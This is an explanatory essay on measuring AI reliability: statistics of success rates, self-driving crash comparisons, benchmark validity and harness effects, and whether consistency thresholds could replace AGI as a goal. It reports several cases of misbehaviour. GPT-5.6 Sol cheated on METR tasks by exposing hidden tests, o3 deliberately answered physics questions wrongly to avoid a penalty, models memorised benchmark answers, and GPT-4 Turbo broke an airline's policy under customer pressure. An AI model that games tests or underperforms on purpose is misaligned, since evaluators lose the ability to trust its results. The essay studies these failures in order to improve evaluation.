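To define "obvious", the organisers could give the task behind each suspected hole to 100 adults without special training. The hole might count as obvious if at least 95 of them can do the task and the system fails at least half of 20 attempts. The system needs repeated attempts because any imperfect system will sometimes fail by chance. If a system succeeds 99.9% of the time on every task, a team that tries 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

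A person might not pass either. A determined team with two months to test almost any adult would probably find something that most people can do and that adult can't, such as recognising a familiar tune or finding their way around their own neighbourhood. Running the same search on a few volunteers would show how many such inabilities to expect in a human.

The larger weakness is that searching for holes doesn't measure how often a system fails in normal use. An inability to solve riddles about mirrors is a hole, but it doesn't matter to an accountant. A system that fails at random on 5% of all tasks would be a poor choice for handling refunds unattended, even though it has no hole under the definition above. The search is a good way to test a claim of generality, but someone who depends on the system for a particular job still needs to know its success rate on that job.

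### The price of proof

Whichever way people choose the number, they have to show that a system meets it. If the system fails with probability *f* on each attempt, independently of the others, its chance of getting through *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, after a perfect record:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

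*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robotics, calculates that the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 perfect trials and 5.8% after 50. A robot that has never failed in 50 trials could still fail about once in 17 trials.

| Success rate to show | Perfect runs needed | Human work if each task takes 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1,160 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 2,360 hours |
| 99% | 299 | about 12,000 hours |
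| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 120,000 hours |

Twelve thousand hours is about six years of full-time work for one person. AI agents are faster and can work in parallel, so they might finish in days. But somebody has to write the tasks and judge the results, and METR's 228-task suite had hardly any tasks that long.

The number of trials needed is manageable when each one is short. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same figure of 299 for detecting harmful responses that occur 1% of the time, and notes that AdvBench, an existing set of 520 prompts, is large enough. Rarer failures require more prompts, and ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would take about three million.

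A system that only just meets the bar, with a true success rate of 99%, has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A system with a 99.9% success rate has a 74% chance. Allowing one failure raises that chance to about 92%, but the tester then needs 473 runs to support the same claim.

*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a third verdict besides pass and fail, "inconclusive", for cases where the confidence interval includes the pass mark. With 50 runs and a pass mark of 85%, an agent would pass with 48 or more successes and fail with 36 or fewer, and anything in between would be inconclusive. Reporting an inconclusive result is frustrating for a company that wants an answer, but it is more honest than announcing that an agent with 43 successes has reached 86%.

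All these calculations assume independent runs. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may not be independent, for example if they share an operator or physical set-up. Failures also cluster in real use. Pan and colleagues studied records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode on Californian roads between 2017 and 2019. For Waymo and Pony AI, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as independent events would. The counts for Cruise and Zoox varied about as much as expected. Where events cluster as strongly as they did for Waymo and Pony AI, testers may need two or three times as many runs for the same confidence.

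To show by testing alone that it meets aviation's target, a system would need to run for three billion hours without a catastrophe. A million copies of an agent could do that in about four months. But to accumulate that many hours, they would have to be doing real work for users, so any catastrophe would happen to those users.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the best example so far of measuring an AI system in real use against a human failure rate. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US baseline at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles and, in 2022, about 1.34 fatal accidents per 100 million miles.

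By the 3/n rule, a car would need to drive about 1.4 million miles without a police-reported crash to show that it has such crashes no more often than human drivers do. To show the same for fatal crashes, it would need about 224 million miles with no fatal crash, or about 354 million with one. Testing can therefore show that a car matches people on common crashes long before it can show this for fatal ones.

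Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% is based on about three such crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately.

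Other comparisons also found fewer crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types. According to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Jang also cites a 2026 analysis that drew on work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. This reduction is smaller than Waymo's own figures, partly because the analysis includes less serious crashes.

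The choice of human reference group can decide whether an AI passes an exam, but it made little difference in a study of insurance claims for self-driving cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes the study, which covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving newer cars with modern safety features.

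Critics also question whether the crashes are comparable. Self-driving companies must report almost any contact that causes damage, while many human drivers never report theirs. Waymo corrects the human injury rate for this using the government's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the correction, Waymo's 82% reduction would fall to about 74%, so most of the gap doesn't come from the correction. Waymo acknowledges that the estimate is national and that reporting may differ between cities.

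In the federal crash records, which cover several companies, Jang also found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies tow a self-driving car whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is minor, so using towing as a sign of severity overstates how bad these crashes were.

The other problem biases the comparison in favour of driverless cars. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, against 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, which removed about 42% of the gap. Whether to make this adjustment depends on the question. Empty cars are a real benefit to a city that wants fewer injuries, but the lack of passengers is not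 evidence of how well a car drives.

The results also apply only where the cars have driven. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways for a similar reason. The national death rate covers every kind of road, so comparing it with Waymo's record would be unfair whether the result favored Waymo or human drivers.

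Counting miles also exposes the public to risk while the evidence accumulates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, propose that independent testers examine a car beforehand, in simulation and on a closed track. They tried this on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It takes very few miles to show that a system is that bad, but a system close to the human rate is much harder to judge this way, because the result depends on how well the staged situations represent real roads.

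## Why a fixed test stops measuring what it was built for

A test of an AI system is useful only if its tasks reflect the ability people want to know about. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A test can specify its tasks, scoring and pass mark clearly and still lack construct validity. It can also lose validity over time, as developers train on the tasks or models find ways to pass without the ability.

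*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence for construct validity. For a test of AI agents that serve an airline's customers, testers would check whether the tasks cover the whole job (content validity) and whether agents with high scores go on to do well with real customers (criterion validity). They would also check that scores correlate with those on similar tests but not with those on unrelated ones. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that when a benchmark's construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

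In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, a simulated customer keeps pushing for a refund or upgrade that the airline's policy forbids. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in and broke the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores for repeated success. An airline that chose between them on those scores alone could have made an expensive mistake, since real customers would soon learn to argue.

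### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores, including the 62.7% and 99.9% that other publications quoted.

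| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's performance far more than reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's context management and no reasoning effort, Astra did better than it did at any effort setting in the standard harness.

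Before Astra came out, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI said the harness threw away the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, as it does in ChatGPT, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI concludes that a benchmark score partly measures settings that readers rarely see.

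ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that interface. The other measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

OpenAI's settings seem fairer for comparing models with people, because the members of the public who played the games for ARC Prize didn't forget their plans after every move. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

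The same model can therefore pass or fail a bar that doesn't specify the harness, depending on which one is used. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If that were the pass mark, Astra would pass at only its three highest effort settings in the standard harness, but at all six with OpenAI's context management. The comparison with human testers is rough because ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, semi-private set of games.

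Readers can easily mix up the harnesses too. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

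### Wrong answers and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real problems in public software projects a model can fix. A program scores each fix by running tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix failed if it used a different name.

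The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which had given o3 trouble. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%.

Some models had also been trained on the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models' recall of the problems, and all three could reproduce details of the original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning contained information memorised from the project's release notes. Leaked answers and faulty tasks make each other worse, because a model that has memorised the required function name can pass a task that a better programmer would fail for not knowing the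 name.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind, but had to withdraw the recommendation later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and engineers who reviewed the same suspicious cases found 249. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an 80.3% pass rate must include broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

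A model can sometimes pass a broken task because the tests are lax enough to accept an incomplete fix, or because the model guesses or remembers what a badly written task requires. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

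OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But it published examples of the flaws, and anyone can look up the tasks.

### How errors limit the consistency a test can certify

Errors in a test matter more when the required success rate is high. Suppose a share *e* of the tasks are so faulty that every correct answer counts as a failure. A flawless system fails those tasks on every attempt, so however many attempts *k* the tester makes,

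pass^k = 1 − e

If 5% of the tasks in a test are faulty, a system can't reach a 99% success rate by solving tasks correctly. A system that scores above 95% has probably learned the faulty answers.

The airline tasks of τ-bench are an extreme case. The *Benchmark* entry on the Princeton dashboard lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and answers that contradict the airline's own policy. Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks themselves and found 25 faulty ones. When they excluded those 25, the average share of tasks that 13 models got right five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the models got only 1.6% of the faulty tasks right all five times. Someone reading the original score would have blamed the agents for inconsistency that came mostly from the test.

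Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so their findings call for some caution. Removing such tasks always raises scores, and a search that starts from failures will miss tasks that accept wrong answers. They did check each suspected task by hand, and the dashboard's count was similar, so they probably didn't just discard the hard ones. An audit should still include a random sample of successes.

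Proving a 99% success rate takes 299 perfect runs. If each run used a different task and 5% of the tasks were faulty, a flawless system would have less than one chance in four million of passing. Even with one faulty task in 1,000, it would fail about a quarter of the time.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tried to build tests on which a perfect score is possible. They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks, had several models answer them, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the share of faulty questions was larger than the reported error rate of leading models. Developers were therefore partly right to blame the test for their models' last few failures.

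But some of the failures were real. On most of the cleaned tests, no model of early 2025 got everything right. When a sentence described someone stirring coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", most models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. Nobody had noticed these failures because developers usually retire a benchmark when scores reach 90% or 95%. Those models are old now, but developers still usually retire benchmarks at the scores where a test of consistency would have to begin.

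Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses an error in the answer key when every model gives the same wrong answer, because nobody inspects the question.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

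| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If the bar were a 40-hour working week, Sol would fail by the first calculation and pass by the other two. METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures robust, but judged from other evidence that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

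Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a weakness. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. Counting them as successes rewards the model for finding the answer, when the test was meant to measure whether it could do the work.

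Kirgis and colleagues argue against counting every win, because a test exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut that depends on a bug in the test may not exist in a real job. This is convincing for someone who wants to employ the agent, since a bookkeeper who edits the auditor's spreadsheet has not balanced the accounts. A consistency threshold should therefore count cheating as failure. But a government worried about hacking should record those runs separately, because breaking into a test's hidden files is evidence of the ability it fears.

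Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would be better than any of the three treatments. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, and testers could check this by varying the wording.

A model can also score below its ability on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it might be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and decided to answer wrongly. A tester who recorded only the answers would have concluded that the model was weak at physics.

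### When the score becomes the goal

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A school that teaches only what is on the exam will raise its results without making its pupils equally better at the subject. AI developers can do the same, without being dishonest, by training on tasks similar to those in a benchmark, tuning the harness to it, or choosing which results to publish.

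Scores now rise so quickly that a pass mark can become useless within a year. On ARC-AGI-3, in the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI released all three models between April and September 2026. The best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 solved 24% of the private puzzles, and ARC Prize released a successor by the next spring.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, also rose close to the maximum. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published a corrected set in June 2026 that reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43.

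A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate good systems from better ones. This can happen without anyone gaming the test, because models may have become good at the task. Researchers can check by giving the models new tasks of the same kind that people find equally hard. If scores hold up, the ability is real, and if they fall sharply, much of the improvement was specific to the old test. ARC Prize's semi-private games are partly a check of this sort, so Astra's result there is more impressive than the same score on the public games would be.

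### Raising the bar fairly

When a system passes a test, critics often demand a harder one, and enthusiasts accuse them of moving the goalposts. Sometimes the critics are right. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but Deep Blue won without it, which gave people good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. Other critics raise the bar only because they dislike the result, and would have kept the old test if the system had failed.

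The two cases differ in whether the reason for the change would still hold if no system had passed. A critic who calls a test a poor proxy should have evidence other than the pass itself, such as leaked answers or a high score from a system that can't do the work the test was meant to predict. The revised bar should apply only to later attempts, and the earlier pass should stay on record as a pass of the earlier version. Running some older systems on both versions also helps readers see how much harder the new one is.

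By this rule, ARC Prize did not move the goalposts when it declined to call Astra AGI, because it had announced the limits of its test at launch. Someone who had promised to accept a top score on ARC-AGI-3 as AGI but then asked for a robot after Astra's result would be moving the goalposts.

The same rule applies to people who want an easier bar. OpenAI's request for a different harness looks suspicious because it came after its models had done badly, but OpenAI identified a specific fault, lost memory, that would handicap any model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize responded well by showing the old scores beside the new ones, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's account of the difference.

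### Which definitions an outsider could use

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from June 2026, includes a similar rule among five criteria for judging definitions of AGI. A definition can do badly on these criteria without being wrong about intelligence. The paper sorts definitions into families by what they count as an achievement and scores one example from each.

| What the definition counts | Testable | Broad | Clear about autonomy | Clear about the comparison | Stable over time |
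|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Doing paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Reaching a level of ability (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching an educated adult's abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

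A definition is clear about autonomy if it specifies whether a system has to set its own goals. It is stable if people fix the threshold in advance, record every change and don't apply changes to results they already know. None of the five definitions got a high mark for stability. ARC Prize announced and explained its move from the first version of its puzzles to the second, but scores on the two versions are not comparable.

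The paper then considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many individual tasks. The demanding comparison makes the claim sound strong, but evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support it only under a definition based on chosen tasks. *A Definition of AGI* also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires the whole range of abilities, and GPT-5 fell short because it had no lasting memory.

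The paper records, separately from the scores, who wrote each definition, who decides whether a system meets it, who profits if one does, and who may change it. Anyone deciding whether to put a definition in a law or contract has good reason to ask who can revise it.

The scores are one author's judgement, as stated in the paper, and nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ones. Some look generous. *A Definition of AGI* gets a high score for testability, although two careful graders could give the same system different totals. So does ARC-AGI, but ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, even though Astra has now nearly reached the maximum on the latest version. The games are easy to score, but no score on them can show whether a system meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to learn any skill a person can as efficiently as a person does.

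### Keeping a test valid

After its audits, OpenAI recommended using tasks that experts write privately, as they did for GDPval. Private tasks are much less likely to leak, but outsiders have a harder time finding mistakes in them. OpenAI and the Princeton researchers could both find mistakes because the tasks they examined were public. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for the opposite policy, publishing results for every question so that others can see what drives a score. Testers can do some of both by letting a few outside auditors see the current tasks and publishing each set after retiring it.

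Auditors should be able to read the full record of what an agent did as well as its final answers. GPT-5.2's memory of the release notes was discovered this way. Long records take a long time to read, so Kirgis and colleagues used AI models to find suspicious passages, then checked those passages by hand. The models also make mistakes, so testers need to compare a sample of their judgments with human ones.

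Anyone who registers a threshold beforehand should also register the harness, the effort setting, and how cheating and broken tasks will be handled. If somebody had registered a 40-hour bar with METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed it at 11.3 hours, and nobody could have picked the 270-hour figure instead. Registration can't make the measurement reliable, though. METR distrusts both figures, so the registered rules should allow an inconclusive result.

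Independent testers remove the most obvious conflict of interest, provided they are independent. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Independent testers also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug in METR's tasks that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

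Replacing a test's tasks protects it from leaks and saturation and corrects known errors. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers of τ-bench issued corrected task sets in March 2026 and marked the original as outdated. But new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, in which case a pass mark of 80% no longer represents the same standard. The pass mark also becomes less meaningful over time if the maintainers keep the old tasks.

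The solution is to keep the comparison with people fixed and let the passing score change. The law firm set its bar at 80 because second-year lawyers produced 80 acceptable drafts out of 100. If the firm writes 100 new briefs and similar lawyers produce only 72 acceptable drafts, the bar for the new set should be 72, so that "as good as a second-year lawyer" keeps its meaning. The firm has to pay lawyers to take every new version of the test, and with 100 drafts the margin of error on their score is about eight points either way, so some of the change in the bar will be due to chance.

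## Can a consistency threshold replace AGI as the target?

People use AGI as a target in at least four ways. Researchers aim for it, companies have put it in contracts, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some people treat it as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. A consistency threshold, a minimum rate of repeated success on stated tasks, would work better than AGI for some of these uses and worse for others.

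### What a target is for

A research goal helps people decide what to work on. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AGI is a bad "North Star" for the field. They say a goal should be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, which means it should suggest clear subgoals and come with a way to measure progress.

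A contract needs conditions that both sides can agree have been met, and Microsoft and OpenAI tried for years to make AGI one of them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. For a time, the test was reportedly the ability to make about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025).

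The companies changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says so outright. Malik's (2026) *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* describes a further revision in July, but the main change he reports, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, was already in the April terms.

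The companies therefore replaced AGI with dates and a cap on payments, which can be verified without testing an AI. This doesn't prove that the old clause had become unworkable, since The Decoder reports that the immediate reason for the new deal was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would break the existing contract. Still, it makes sense to consider whether a date would be enough before writing a consistency threshold into a contract.

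A forecasting question needs an answer that everybody will accept when the time comes. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, from a site where people predict future events, sets four conditions for a single system:

- It can reliably pass a Turing test.
- It scores at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam.
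- It learns to explore all 24 rooms of an old video game in under 100 hours of play.

If people dispute a result, the question's author and two experts of his choosing take a vote.

A harder Metaculus question, copied in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, requires a system that can assemble a detailed model car and "reliably pass" a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it. Yet a single demonstration is enough to meet the requirement. If a system fools the judges one time in ten, a developer who runs ten tests has a 65% chance of at least one success to announce. To give "reliably" a definite meaning, the question would have to state how many tests the system must take and how many it must pass.

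Morris and colleagues note that leading AI companies use their safety frameworks to look for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A company that finds one has reason to add safeguards whether or not the system is AGI. Companies have therefore already replaced AGI with more specific thresholds for deciding when to add safeguards, but these are thresholds for capability, not consistency.

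### The argument for a replacement

The following case for a consistency threshold is a rough reconstruction from claims by people who were mostly arguing about other things.

1. A target should be something people can check.
2. People can't check AGI, as they now use the term.
3. What mainly separates current AI systems from dependable workers is consistency.
4. People can check whether a system meets a consistency threshold.
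5. Therefore, a consistency threshold should replace AGI as the target.

Goldfeder and colleagues want targets to be checkable, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the fullest case that AGI is not a checkable target. Demis Hassabis comes closest to claiming that consistency is the main gap, since he has said AI systems are too inconsistent to count as fully general. Pan and colleagues come closest to claiming that a threshold is checkable, because they think established engineering methods can work for AI agents once someone defines the failures and operating conditions. None of them concludes that a consistency threshold should replace AGI.

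### Does a target have to be checkable?

Contracts and forecasting questions need conditions that people can check in order to avoid disputes, but a research goal can be useful even if nobody can say when it has been met. Medical researchers try to improve health, for example, and they only need to know whether they are making progress. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly ask for a measure of progress rather than a threshold.

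*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes four functions of a definition: deciding whether a system qualifies, giving people a shared vocabulary, supporting forecasts and triggering precautions. A shared vocabulary can be vaguer than a contract, and false alarms that would be unacceptable in a final verdict may be acceptable in a trigger for precautions. It is therefore reasonable to require that most targets be checkable, but not all to the same standard.

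People can't check whether a system is AGI as the term is now used, because the leading definitions measure different things and the same system can meet one and fail another. Better evidence about the system won't resolve that conflict. The same paper compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are words from politics, art and morality that both describe and evaluate, so people keep disagreeing about them even when they agree on the facts.

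Anyone can make AGI checkable by listing some tests, as Metaculus did, but it is hard to keep the list close to what people meant by AGI. A developer could train one model specifically for the pronoun questions, the SAT and the video game, add a convincing chatbot, and meet all four conditions with a system that can't book a train ticket. Any target, including a consistency threshold, has to be checkable and also track what people care about.

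### Is consistency the main thing missing?

Writing about the models of early 2026, Todd lists several things that they did worse than almost all humans:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- navigating websites and piloting drones
- dealing with people who try to cheat them
- learning from experience over more than about a week
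- knowing how confident to be in a statement

The first item may already be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person a working week. But a system with no lasting memory forgets a client every time, so it lacks an ability rather than performing inconsistently across runs.

Repeated runs give a rough idea of how many of a model's failures come from inconsistency and how many from inability. On GAIA, the test of web research and reasoning that the Princeton researchers used, GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of questions correctly and had an outcome consistency of 0.60. A model would get these figures if it always got 38% of the questions right, always got 12% wrong, and had an even chance on the remaining half. On that reading, the even-chance questions account for about two-thirds of its failures, so inconsistency is the larger problem.

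The longer tasks in METR's suite suggest the opposite. GPT-5, an older model, always failed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and had mixed results on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, those tasks account for only a third of its failures. Some of the constant failures on either test could be due to faulty tasks or the software around the model. Neither test requires a system to learn a job over several months, so both would miss the weakness in learning from experience that Todd lists.

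Learning on the job can matter more than consistency at the start. Suppose an office answers 100 letters a month. A new clerk gets 20 wrong in her first month and halves her mistakes every month after that, while an agent that can't learn gets 10 wrong every month. The agent would score better on a test in the first month. By the end of the fourth month, the clerk has made fewer mistakes in total, and over the year she makes about 40 to the agent's 120.

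The argument for a consistency threshold uses "consistency" in two senses. Hassabis meant even performance across tasks, and in that sense a missing ability is a kind of inconsistency. A consistency threshold, however, measures whether a system succeeds repeatedly at the same tasks. The claim that consistency is the main gap is most plausible in the first sense, while the claim that people can check it is most plausible in the second. A system could therefore succeed reliably on the tested tasks and still have most of the problems that made people ask for even performance.

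A deeper objection is that a consistency threshold ignores how efficiently a system learns. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", a definition that Goldfeder and colleagues quote. His measure accounts for what the system started with, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new tasks. Suppose two systems both answer 99% of letters correctly, one after reading 20 examples and the other after reading two million. They do equally well on a consistency threshold, but if they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

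An employer whose work never changes can ignore this difference. But if the office introduces a new form every month, the system that needs two million examples will never catch up. Meeting a consistency threshold on one job is, by itself, little evidence that a system can do the next one.

### The old disputes come back

The law firm had to make six choices before testing an AI system on supply contracts. A consistency threshold settles only one of them, the required success rate (including the number of repetitions). Someone still has to make the other five, and most disagreements about AGI come from those choices.

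A threshold of "99% success on most cognitive tasks" would be as hard to check as AGI, for the same reasons. Listing the tasks would help, but a long list makes the threshold very hard to meet. Suppose a system must demonstrate a 99% success rate on each of 100 kinds of task by completing 299 runs of each without a failure. A system with a true success rate of 99.9% has a 74% chance of passing for any one kind, but practically no chance of passing for all 100. A 90% chance of passing for all 100 would require a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 280,000. The tester could allow some failures, but would then need more than the 29,900 runs this test already takes.

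It is also hard to set the threshold without a reference group. If the 99% represents how often people succeed, the tester has to choose the people and measure their performance. If it is based on how much harm failures cause, no reference group is necessary, but passing doesn't mean that the system is human-level. That would be fine for many employers, but not for someone who wanted a replacement for AGI, because it leaves out the comparison with humans that made AGI interesting.

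Who sets the threshold also matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's ability to contest, certify and revise the definitions it relies on, rather than inherit them from a foreign company with a stake in them. The paper adds that giving this power to an unaccountable domestic body would only change who controls the definitions. A consistency threshold raises the same concern, because a government that adopts a company's 99% figure probably also adopts the company's choice of tasks.

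A consistency threshold is therefore much easier to check than AGI when it covers a narrow set of tasks, but it loses this advantage as the set expands toward the range of abilities AGI implies.

### A calculator, an open problem and a dangerous ability

A pocket calculator gives the right answer to the same sum every time, so it would pass almost any consistency threshold for arithmetic. It should pass, but it isn't what anyone hoped for from AGI. A defender of the threshold can require success on many kinds of task, but then has to decide which kinds and how many.

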